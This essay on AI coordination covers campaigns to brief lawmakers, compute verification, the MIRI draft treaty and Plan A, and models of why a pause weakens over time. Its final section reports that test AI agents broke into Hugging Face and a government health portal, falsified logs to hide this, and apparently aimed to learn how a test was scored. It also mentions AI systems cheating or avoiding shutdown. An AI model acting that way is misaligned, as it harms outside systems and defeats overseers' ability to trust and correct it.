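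That comparison holds only if governments share the goal, and so far mostly campaigners do. The nuclear case also shows that a shared goal may not be enough. Manheim notes that the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan accepted the aim of preventing nuclear weapons but disagreed about the method, and the two sides then agreed on nothing for years. He says the world was lucky that nuclear weapons spread slowly enough to allow for this delay, so he wants talks on AI to start now.

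One of Manheim's readers pointed out that MIRI had already drafted a treaty. Manheim answered that such drafts won't determine what governments eventually sign. Another reader called it premature to say that China or the United States would never agree, since nobody knows what either would refuse outright or what it would accept in exchange. I think this is right about China in particular, because pessimists often infer its position from its interests, and no one has tested that position with an offer.

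Grace makes the same point in her April 2026 post. She asks whether anyone really thinks the heads of the AI companies couldn't work out how to verify and police a pause. One of them was on a world championship team in Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating, and another is famous for getting complicated things done faster than anyone thought possible. "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this", she writes. Grace poses questions and offers no evidence that a pause would succeed. A pessimist can answer some of them, for instance by saying that executives have investors and that a Chinese leader would want proof. But the post is useful because she asks pessimists to say which step would fail.

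### Why Soares turned to governments

Soares argued in October 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't make governments act sensibly, and three years later he was campaigning for a treaty. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) partly explains why. He had noticed in private meetings with elected officials in Washington that the message was getting through, and he told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book. He writes in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that he has been speaking to elected officials since mid-2023, and increasingly often.

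He describes a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

The book's endorsements gave Soares some evidence he could make public. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Legislators who agree in private but stay silent in public have not yet done much to make a treaty more likely.

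In 2022 Soares had doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. By 2025 he seemed to think they had been too timid. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have roughly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Politicians treated it as red tape for an ordinary industry, and Soares thinks this was reasonable, since nobody who expected AI to kill everyone would ask for annual reports. A friend who helped write the bill thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares admits that both of them could interpret the evidence to fit what they already believed.

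He does not take back his 2022 argument there. Governments could handle crises badly even if officials respond well to a plain warning. He appears to have changed his mind more about whether officials will listen and how to spend his own time than about how competent governments are.

Another researcher told Soares that attitudes in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares thought this was partly true. But he said officials had been surprisingly receptive before the most striking advances, and examples of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had persuaded people at least as much. These causes are hard to separate. If the other researcher is right, leaders will learn about the danger from events whether or not anyone briefs them, and a lack of campaigning explains less of governments' inaction.

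### What counts as trying

The test-ban talks, with their negotiators, expert studies and bargaining over inspections, are a reasonable standard for a serious attempt. By that standard, nobody had tried by the summer of 2026, since no government is publicly known to have offered another a mutual halt to work on superintelligence, let alone negotiated the terms.

Campaigners had tried to inform officials, but on a small scale. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes an early effort in 2023, when one person travelled to Washington, emailed congressional offices without introductions and had about 50 to 70 meetings with staff. ControlAI ran the largest later effort for which there are good figures. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, with fewer than 15 employees (ControlAI, 2026).

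lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, breaks this down further. About three people worked on the British Parliament and the equivalent of 1.2 on the US Congress, where they had briefed 18 members in person. lgonza also counted meetings between British ministers and companies or groups favourable to AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. There were at least 530, against about one for ControlAI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament and companies concentrate on ministers. But ministers are the people who would negotiate a treaty, and hardly anyone was talking to them about losing control of AI.

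The British campaign for the Climate Change Act suggests how much work a new law can take. Friends of the Earth, with some 120 to 150 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The campaign took three and a half years, even though most politicians already accepted that the climate was warming. That was for a law in one country, so it would be surprising if a few dozen people had obtained a treaty between rival states.

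### What happens when legislators are briefed

ControlAI's British campaign provides the best available record of how politicians react when the danger is explained to them. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), by a ControlAI policy adviser, covers meetings held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Some people assumed that engineers program everything an AI system does. Many parliamentarians had been lobbied about the benefits of AI and were glad to hear about the risks.

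ControlAI asked the British politicians it met to sign a public statement, because politeness often hides what they think of a meeting, and one in three signed. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, and the success rate among people who had not supported it before their meeting was about 48.5%, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs had signed. The analysis declares a conflict of interest, since its writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped found. They also gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft.

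*The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's approach, argues from these results that many policy experts were wrong to warn that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and superintelligence. Alfour thinks most politicians had never heard of either, so the obstacle was ignorance rather than resistance to persuasion. One reader replied that he didn't know who these experts were or exactly what they had said. The complaint is fair, but the signatures are still good evidence that the subject is not too strange to raise in a parliament.

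They are weaker evidence about a treaty. Politicians who accept a 45-minute briefing from a stranger are probably more open-minded than those who don't, and the meetings presented one side of an argument. The statement says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and cites the warnings about extinction. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems, so a Labour MP could sign it without asking for anything the government had not already promised. It does not mention a treaty or a ban.

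ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* says that the group has since moved on to arguing for a prohibition, as legislators came to understand the problem. A multiparty group of Canadian MPs and senators has signed a statement asking their country to negotiate a verified international ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. This request is much closer to the one whose feasibility researchers dispute. But Canada is not building superintelligence, so its politicians would mainly be asking other countries to show restraint.

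By the time lgonza wrote, the campaign in Britain had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not yet considered it. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading a push for that recognition through ControlAI. Neither the amendment nor the recognition had become law.

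### What officials say they believe

Researchers have rarely surveyed officials about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which surveyed 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and automated surgery. Local officials don't negotiate treaties, and opinions on self-driving cars are weak evidence of opinions on superintelligence.

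The most relevant survey, published on 2 September 2026, is the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). It reports that most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the first survey of its kind. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals or admirals. Nearly half had worked in the defence department and a third in the president's executive office.

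This is encouraging for people who think informed officials would favour restraint, but 111 volunteers can't represent the American government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which makes the sample unrepresentative of officials in general but more useful for judging what well-informed ones might think. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against racing to superintelligence. Respondents who find a risk intolerable may not support a treaty to limit it, since some could want better safety work or a larger American lead first.

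Politicians' public statements are another rough measure. *What Washington Says About AGI* searched statements by members of Congress and found roughly 20 (about 4%) who seemed to take AGI seriously. At least one of them, the Republican Rick Crawford, worried only about losing an AI race. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists quotations from officials to show that an increasing number recognise the threat. One official says that "there are people that say it takes over", which shows that he has heard the argument but not that he believes it.

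Roussel and colleagues conclude that fear of losing control had become a real driver of policy. They cite American polls from 2023, Biden's executive order on AI that October, and the network of safety institutes that eleven countries and the EU agreed to form in May 2024. But ControlAI says that awareness among decision-makers "barely exists". Both descriptions may be partly true, since a handful of officials could have created these policies while most of their colleagues knew very little. The policies also depended on who was in office, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back.

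### The October 2025 statement and the split among researchers

In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The 2023 statement had only asked governments to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI, which someone could support while racing to build AI more carefully than everyone else.

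FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, thought the new statement revealed a division that the old one had hidden. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) describes two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, because of competition with China or between companies, and want their own side to build it first and safely. People in Camp B do not want anyone to race. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement. Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did.

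The division affects whether the AI safety field counts as having tried coordination. If many people who explain AI risk to governments also believe that superintelligence is inevitable, officials may be hearing warnings about the danger along with advice to win the race. A repost of Tegmark's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that most of the money and influence in effective altruism supports Camp A, but this is one person's impression, given without figures. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that even researchers' best plans depend on a political agreement that is still far off.

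Several readers disliked the division into two camps. One proposed adding a third group for people who are uncertain and want to fund both safety research and efforts to stop the race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls his framing counterproductive. A researcher who thinks a treaty would be best, but doubts it will happen and works on safety in case it doesn't, belongs in neither camp. Many of the pessimists described so far seem to hold roughly this view.

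### How much a missing treaty should count

The argument that nobody has tried is partly about how to treat evidence, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Someone who sees a 30% chance that an agreement is attainable once leaders understand the danger would expect it to be attainable in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds and unattainable in the other 700.

No treaty appeared in the years when leaders were unaware, but even in the 300 favourable worlds the chance of this was, say, 98%. That leaves 294 favourable worlds and all 700 unfavourable ones, so the missing treaty barely changes your estimate, which falls from 30% to 29.6% (294 out of 994).

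Suppose instead that leaders do understand, and a year passes without an agreement. If an agreement was attainable, the chance of such a year might be only 50%. That leaves 150 worlds where an agreement is attainable and 700 where it is not, so the estimate falls from 30% to 17.6%. A second such year would lower it to 9.7%.

| What you observe | How likely if an agreement is attainable | How likely if it isn't | Estimate after starting at 30% |
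|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty while leaders are unaware | 98% | 100% | 29.6% |
| No treaty in a year when leaders half understand | 85% | 100% | 26.7% |
| No treaty in a year when leaders understand | 50% | 100% | 17.6% |

So one year of inaction by informed leaders is far stronger evidence against coordination than all the earlier inaction. This supports those who call pessimism premature, but only against pessimists who argue from the lack of a treaty. The calculation never raises the estimate above 30%. Someone who starts at 3% because of the Baruch Plan, or because AI is so profitable, will stay near 3%.

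The 30% is also conditional on leaders understanding. If there is a 40% chance that they will understand in time, the chance of an agreement by that route is 12%.

### Objections

Informed officials may judge the risk to be lower than campaigners do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies greatly. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most respondents gave a lower figure. In another survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

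A minister who consulted these experts might reasonably put the risk at 5%. In the invented game described earlier, a risk that high makes mutual restraint worthwhile, but each country would need to be about 72% confident that the other would hold back. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% risk is unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times smaller. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't give countries the trust in each other that an agreement requires.

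Vice President Vance had already read a detailed scenario of AI escaping human control when an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem, but some of Soares's friends heard someone intent on a suicidal race. Vance's answer fits the case in the invented game where a country might stop if it could trust the other. Telling him more about the danger would not resolve his worry about China, but an offer from China might.

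One analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a "valley of doom", in which leaders who partly understand AI mostly want to race, and only those who fully understand it want to stop. If this is right, a campaign that leaves leaders with only a partial understanding could do harm. Soares thinks that people who talk only about dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons can make things worse. ControlAI tries to avoid this by talking about extinction from the start, but neither can control which parts of a briefing officials remember.

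Believing that AI is dangerous may not lead to action either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The poll covers voters, not officials, and voters may feel they can do nothing about AI. But elected officials pay attention to what voters rank highly, so even a president who feared AI might gain little politically from a treaty.

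A more basic problem is that people can use "not really tried" to excuse any failure. If talks collapse, a determined optimist can say that the leaders didn't truly understand. In the invented example, someone who treats ten years of inaction as ten unaware years still puts the chance of an agreement at about 26%. If the leaders had understood throughout, the estimate should be close to zero. The argument is worth little unless its supporters say in advance what would count as a fair test. One possible test would start once the American and Chinese leaders had both said publicly that superintelligence could escape everyone's control. If neither then made the other a specific offer within a year, or if one leader refused the other's offer, that would count heavily against the optimists.

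Some people understand the proposal and oppose it on its merits. Scher and colleagues list serious drawbacks of their own plan. It would give up useful AI, surrender America's technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some new ways for authoritarian rule to arise. They think racing carries a greater risk of tyranny, but a treaty that lets an international body decide who may own AI chips and what research is legal would concentrate a lot of power.

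An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark gave different reasons for refusing to sign the 2025 statement. He thought that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition, and that a ban would push companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. Another reader objected to making public support a condition, since vaccines and seatbelt laws had met wide opposition. On definitions, Tegmark responds much as Manheim does, by leaving the exact wording to legislators once they want a ban. That doesn't address the worry about secrecy, which depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden project.

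## 2025 to 2026: what an agreement would need, and how long it would take

Before signing a ban on superintelligence, a government would want to know that its rival's declared data centres were doing only permitted work and that the rival had no secret ones. Most proposals for checking this rely on tracking chips. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

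### How inspectors would check

Governments would begin by declaring their large data centres and the chips inside them. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large sites that countries could declare. But the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

Inspectors would then compare the declarations with other evidence of where the chips are. Chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan have records of what they sold and to whom. Scher and colleagues also propose intelligence gathering, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Engineers could also set up chips to confirm their approximate location by signing messages with a secret key. Inspectors could then check a chip's location without visiting,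 but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. According to the UN, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors at a few factories could trace each new chip to a licensed buyer.

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training, which makes a model more capable, from inference, which runs a finished model for its users. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how they might do this without watching everything. Devices on the data centre's network record its traffic, the operator commits in advance to a record of the work, and inspectors check random samples against that record. For example, if 1% of the pieces of work were forbidden and inspectors checked 500 at random, they would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one forbidden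 piece.

Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A government could still run a covert project on the remaining 1.5%. It would gain little by linking up ordinary computers instead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the largest training run across scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. Training a leading model on phones and home computers would take 5–10% of all such devices in the world, which no government could organise in secret.

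No single check has to be reliable if there are several. Six checks that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together catch it about 88% of the time if they were independent. A government that fooled one might know how to fool the others, so the true figure would probably be lower.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) concludes that workable verification methods exist for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement might have to leave those devices out, as the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. That would matter less for limits on superintelligence, which is unlikely to be trained on a mobile device.

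The equipment for monitoring data centres does not yet exist in a form that two hostile governments could trust. Astral Codex Ten estimates that getting it ready would take one to two years. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from people who want the agreement, and they don't account for the secrets that inspectors might learn.

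### A halt or a slowdown

Scher and colleagues first published their draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would be strict even for existing models, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit.

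Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but about two weeks to reach 10²². A small private cluster could therefore do a good deal of research without breaking the ban on large runs.

The draft also restricts research, partly because better algorithms let developers get more from each chip, so a limit on computation gradually allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people doing research than to count chips.

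The halt has to be global. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a different course, called Plan A. It describes, year by year, what its writers think governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario assumes the American government does what its writers recommend, but is meant to show China and everyone else behaving realistically.

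In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They take joint control of the chip supply, move nearly all existing chips to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect them. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes a temporary pause in training while they negotiate the permanent rules. Companies then resume work under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In 2035 they pause when AI is as good as the top human experts, and use those systems to study how to control smarter ones. They restart in 2040, although the plan allows a longer pause if nobody has worked out how to control smarter systems.

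| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Delay superintelligence until 2040 |
| Limit on training | None above 10²⁴ FLOP | A capability ceiling that rises until 2035 |
| AI research | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Allowed, but companies must publish it |
| Chips | Monitored sites only, above 16 H100s | Licensed sites, with computing power still growing |
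| When it ends | When superintelligence can be built safely | In 2040, or later if control remains unsolved |

Plan A favors a slowdown over a halt because a halt is unlikely to last. Any agreement may eventually break down, and the longer one lasts, the more time a covert project has and the less hardware a dangerous AI needs. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates about a 50% chance that the plan's own deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach top-expert AI undetected by then. By these estimates, governments are much more likely to abandon the agreement openly than to hide such a project from inspectors.

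The 10% figure depends on how much compute matters. The writers think a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. In one branch of the story, it has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, when the world has about 200 million. A reader asked why it would need more than ten years to do what the open projects could have done in roughly one. The answer was that progress comes mostly from compute, and the covert project has very little.

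But Plan A also makes companies publish their research, so a covert project could use everyone else's discoveries. The plan is meant to limit this by letting AI improve mainly through more chips and holding back better algorithms. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project wanted to restrict the sharing of research as well, fearing someone would find an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both learned such an algorithm, each government could run it in secret. One contributor to the scenario, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, would rather heavily restrict the chip supply and expects this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

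### Whether China would accept, and other objections

Plan A gives two reasons why China might agree. Chinese leaders would share America's fears of losing control and of social disruption. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, questions the second reason. It estimates the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Chinese leaders might not believe that a short delay in AI would ruin them, and might see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. Kokotajlo conceded that this would significantly weaken his argument. He added that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. This would not help if both sides expected to win.

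Even if the United States and China both wanted an agreement, they might not be able to agree on its terms. One critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks China might accept equality in AI but would reject a deal that locked in American superiority. Another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If they are right, no terms would satisfy both governments, though past agreements have sometimes looked equally hopeless until shortly before the signing.

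A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing and then cheating, because even if its covert project failed, it would have lost little and the deal would have slowed the Americans. If China were caught, however, the United States would resume development, and China would be back in a race it had been losing.

Plan A would discourage a renewed race by letting each side destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. The critical review calls this dangerous unless the two sides first agree on how to settle disputes. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators consider it unsafe, and the two presidents bargain and shout until Xi gives way. The review also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect an incoming missile, but the warning of an AI disaster might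 come from a panel of experts who disagree. Kokotajlo replied that muddling through would still go better with inspections. He is probably right about inspections, but it is less clear that giving each side the power to wreck the other's economy would help.

The same inspections could help governments spy on their own citizens. If most business and politics came to depend on AI, officials with access to data centres could read much of that activity. The review finds that Plan A guarantees privacy for only a small share of AI use. Kokotajlo said the plan would still work with much more private use, and argued that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

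Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that an American president cannot simply reorganise the AI industry, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear property and constitutional claims. So it may be hard to obtain the authority to inspect the chips, even if they are quite easy to count. Briefing the president more thoroughly would not remove these institutional obstacles.

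### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Even a pause that both sides respect becomes more fragile with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Compute keeps growing while they pause, so each country could advance faster if it cheated later. The visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, but the leader has less time to respond.

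If only the leader stops, the follower still advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In Gan's example, learning from the leader initially accounts for about 81% of the follower's progress. The follower learns less as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays fixed unless the follower cheats. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up, while one that waited until month 24 would need only 5.74 months.

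Gan then asks when the two countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs come from assumed values for survival and strategic control, an assumed development cost, and risks of catastrophe of 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

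If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. If *q* is the chance that they do, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. This equals the 2.5 from compliance when *q* is about 32%. Above that, cheating is worse than complying on average, so inspectors don't have to be very good. But with a 32% chance of being caught, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a nervous government would want more protection.

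The shorter the response window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. If inspectors make findings at random at a rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27*m*. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Gain left after paying it |
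|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Cooperation stops producing a net gain at month 18.9, when the response window falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but they would cost more than cooperation is worth. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme, that point would come earlier, at month 10.9.

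If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile for longer, through month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause in the example would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

It would also help if the two countries agreed to do equal amounts of safety research and verified that they had done so. In Gan's illustration, this cuts the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting, and cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

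### Setting Gan's clock against Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, about twice as long as the best of these results. The comparison is rough because Gan's example freezes AI when it can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A freezes it at a more advanced stage. The two countries would probably also be more equal by 2035, since Plan A deliberately lets others catch up with the leaders, and in Gan's model greater equality shortens cooperation. With both countries starting level, cooperation lasts only until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, and never begins if a six-month lead is enough.

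Extending Gan's formula for equal rivals to month 60, with a 12-month lead still decisive, gives a response window of about half a month. Monitoring would then have to cost roughly one-thirteenth of the assumed amount for cooperation to remain worthwhile. But the assumed cost is very high. At the start of the main example, monitoring already consumes more than half of what each country gains from cooperating. The initial hardware, which Kokotajlo estimates at less than $10 billion, would cost very little compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Gan's cost could still be realistic if it had to include the harm from inspectors exposing military secrets, which the model leaves out.

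Plan A also addresses growing compute. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo warned that a broken deal could restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. He therefore wants countries to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal, so that they return to roughly where they started. If the threat is believable and the destruction quick, the response window would shrink less, and a country that cheated would have to protect its new chips as well as hide them.

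Gan's result also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Gan assumes that a country always gains by cheating if nobody responds. With the other numbers unchanged, this stops being true if leaders think a country racing alone has more than a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that believed this would not want to cheat even if it were certain to escape detection.

Greater fear of catastrophe can also weaken the threat that deters cheating. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the main example with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, a leader that discovers cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than race. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. With a lower risk of 28%, cooperation lasts almost no time at the baseline cost, because avoiding a race is worth less.

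A pause of a year or two could still make catastrophe much less likely. In Gan's example, a 12-month mutual pause spent on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, assuming that the first country to complete its AI programme ends the danger from the other. A 24-month pause cuts it to 7% under that assumption, but only to 79% without it.

### A time budget

An agreement also has to begin early enough. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose American and Chinese leaders become convinced of the danger in mid-2027 and negotiate for a year. If engineers then take the one to two years that Astral Codex Ten allows to get verification ready, the agreement would take effect between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

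Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. After that, AI systems could improve their successors without waiting for human researchers, and progress might speed up sharply. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone builds such systems, but on this timetable it would come six to 18 months too late.

Starting work on verification earlier changes the result more than any other step that doesn't require a president's agreement.

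| When work on verification starts | When it is ready | When the agreement takes effect | Compared with the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028, after the negotiations | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 | 6 to 18 months late |
| Mid-2027, once leaders are persuaded | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | From 6 months early to 6 months late |
| End of 2026, before leaders are persuaded | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | Mid-2028 to end of 2028 | On time, or up to 6 months early |

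Companies and charities can pay for much of this work without waiting for a treaty. Harack argues that investing now would reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns about it, which would give governments more agreements to choose from later. According to the overview of compute verification, the rules governments discuss will depend largely on what they can check. Working equipment would also remove an easy reason for officials to dismiss a ban, namely that nobody can verify it.

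The timetable's weakest assumption is that negotiation would take only one year. The six earlier agreements took between two and nine years after leaders began to take the danger seriously. If this one took two years, it would start in mid-2029 at the earliest, even if the equipment were already built.

Governments could save time by starting with cruder checks. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips and develop less intrusive methods later. Kokotajlo suggests equipping existing data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. A temporary freeze of this kind would be easier to verify than Plan A's permanent rules, because inspectors would not have to decide which new training was safe. It would also be more intrusive and stop more useful work, so leaders would accept it only if they were badly frightened.

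The United States could also slow its own companies while it negotiated. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate at home first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Scher and colleagues think a lone American pause would add about six months, and in Gan's example it adds 12. Either would be long enough if verification were ready by mid-2029, but not if it took until mid-2030.

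Kokotajlo's date may also be too early. It is a median, so he sees an even chance that automation comes later, and Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose medians range from 2028 to 2033. If automation comes at the end of 2033, the original timetable would finish at least three years before it, and leaders could negotiate for four years and still have verification ready by mid-2033. Some critics of Plan A expect superintelligence to take much longer than that, or doubt that AI progress will continue as Plan A describes. They see plenty of time for an agreement but much less reason to make one now.

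Slower progress would help only if governments used the extra years. A minister who hears that the danger is due in 2033 may wait until 2032 to deal with it, which would leave less time than the original timetable allowed.

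## 2026: what leaders did once the danger was public

The year 2026 has come closest so far to testing whether awareness of the danger makes states coordinate. During the summer, AI systems broke into outside computers without anyone telling them to. In September several heads of AI companies called for slower progress, and the presidents of the United States and China, who met three times between May and November, discussed AI. By 4 December their governments had agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but they had not agreed to limit its development.

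### A small warning with a clear cause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Other AI companies then reported similar incidents, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

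These incidents only partly fit the idea of a warning shot for loss of control. The agents acted on other people's systems in ways their makers had not intended, and tried to conceal it. But people regained control, and the agents were far from superintelligent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored. A minister could reasonably see this as an early sign of machines that nobody can stop, or as a hacking problem, for which the usual remedies are better security and someone to contact.

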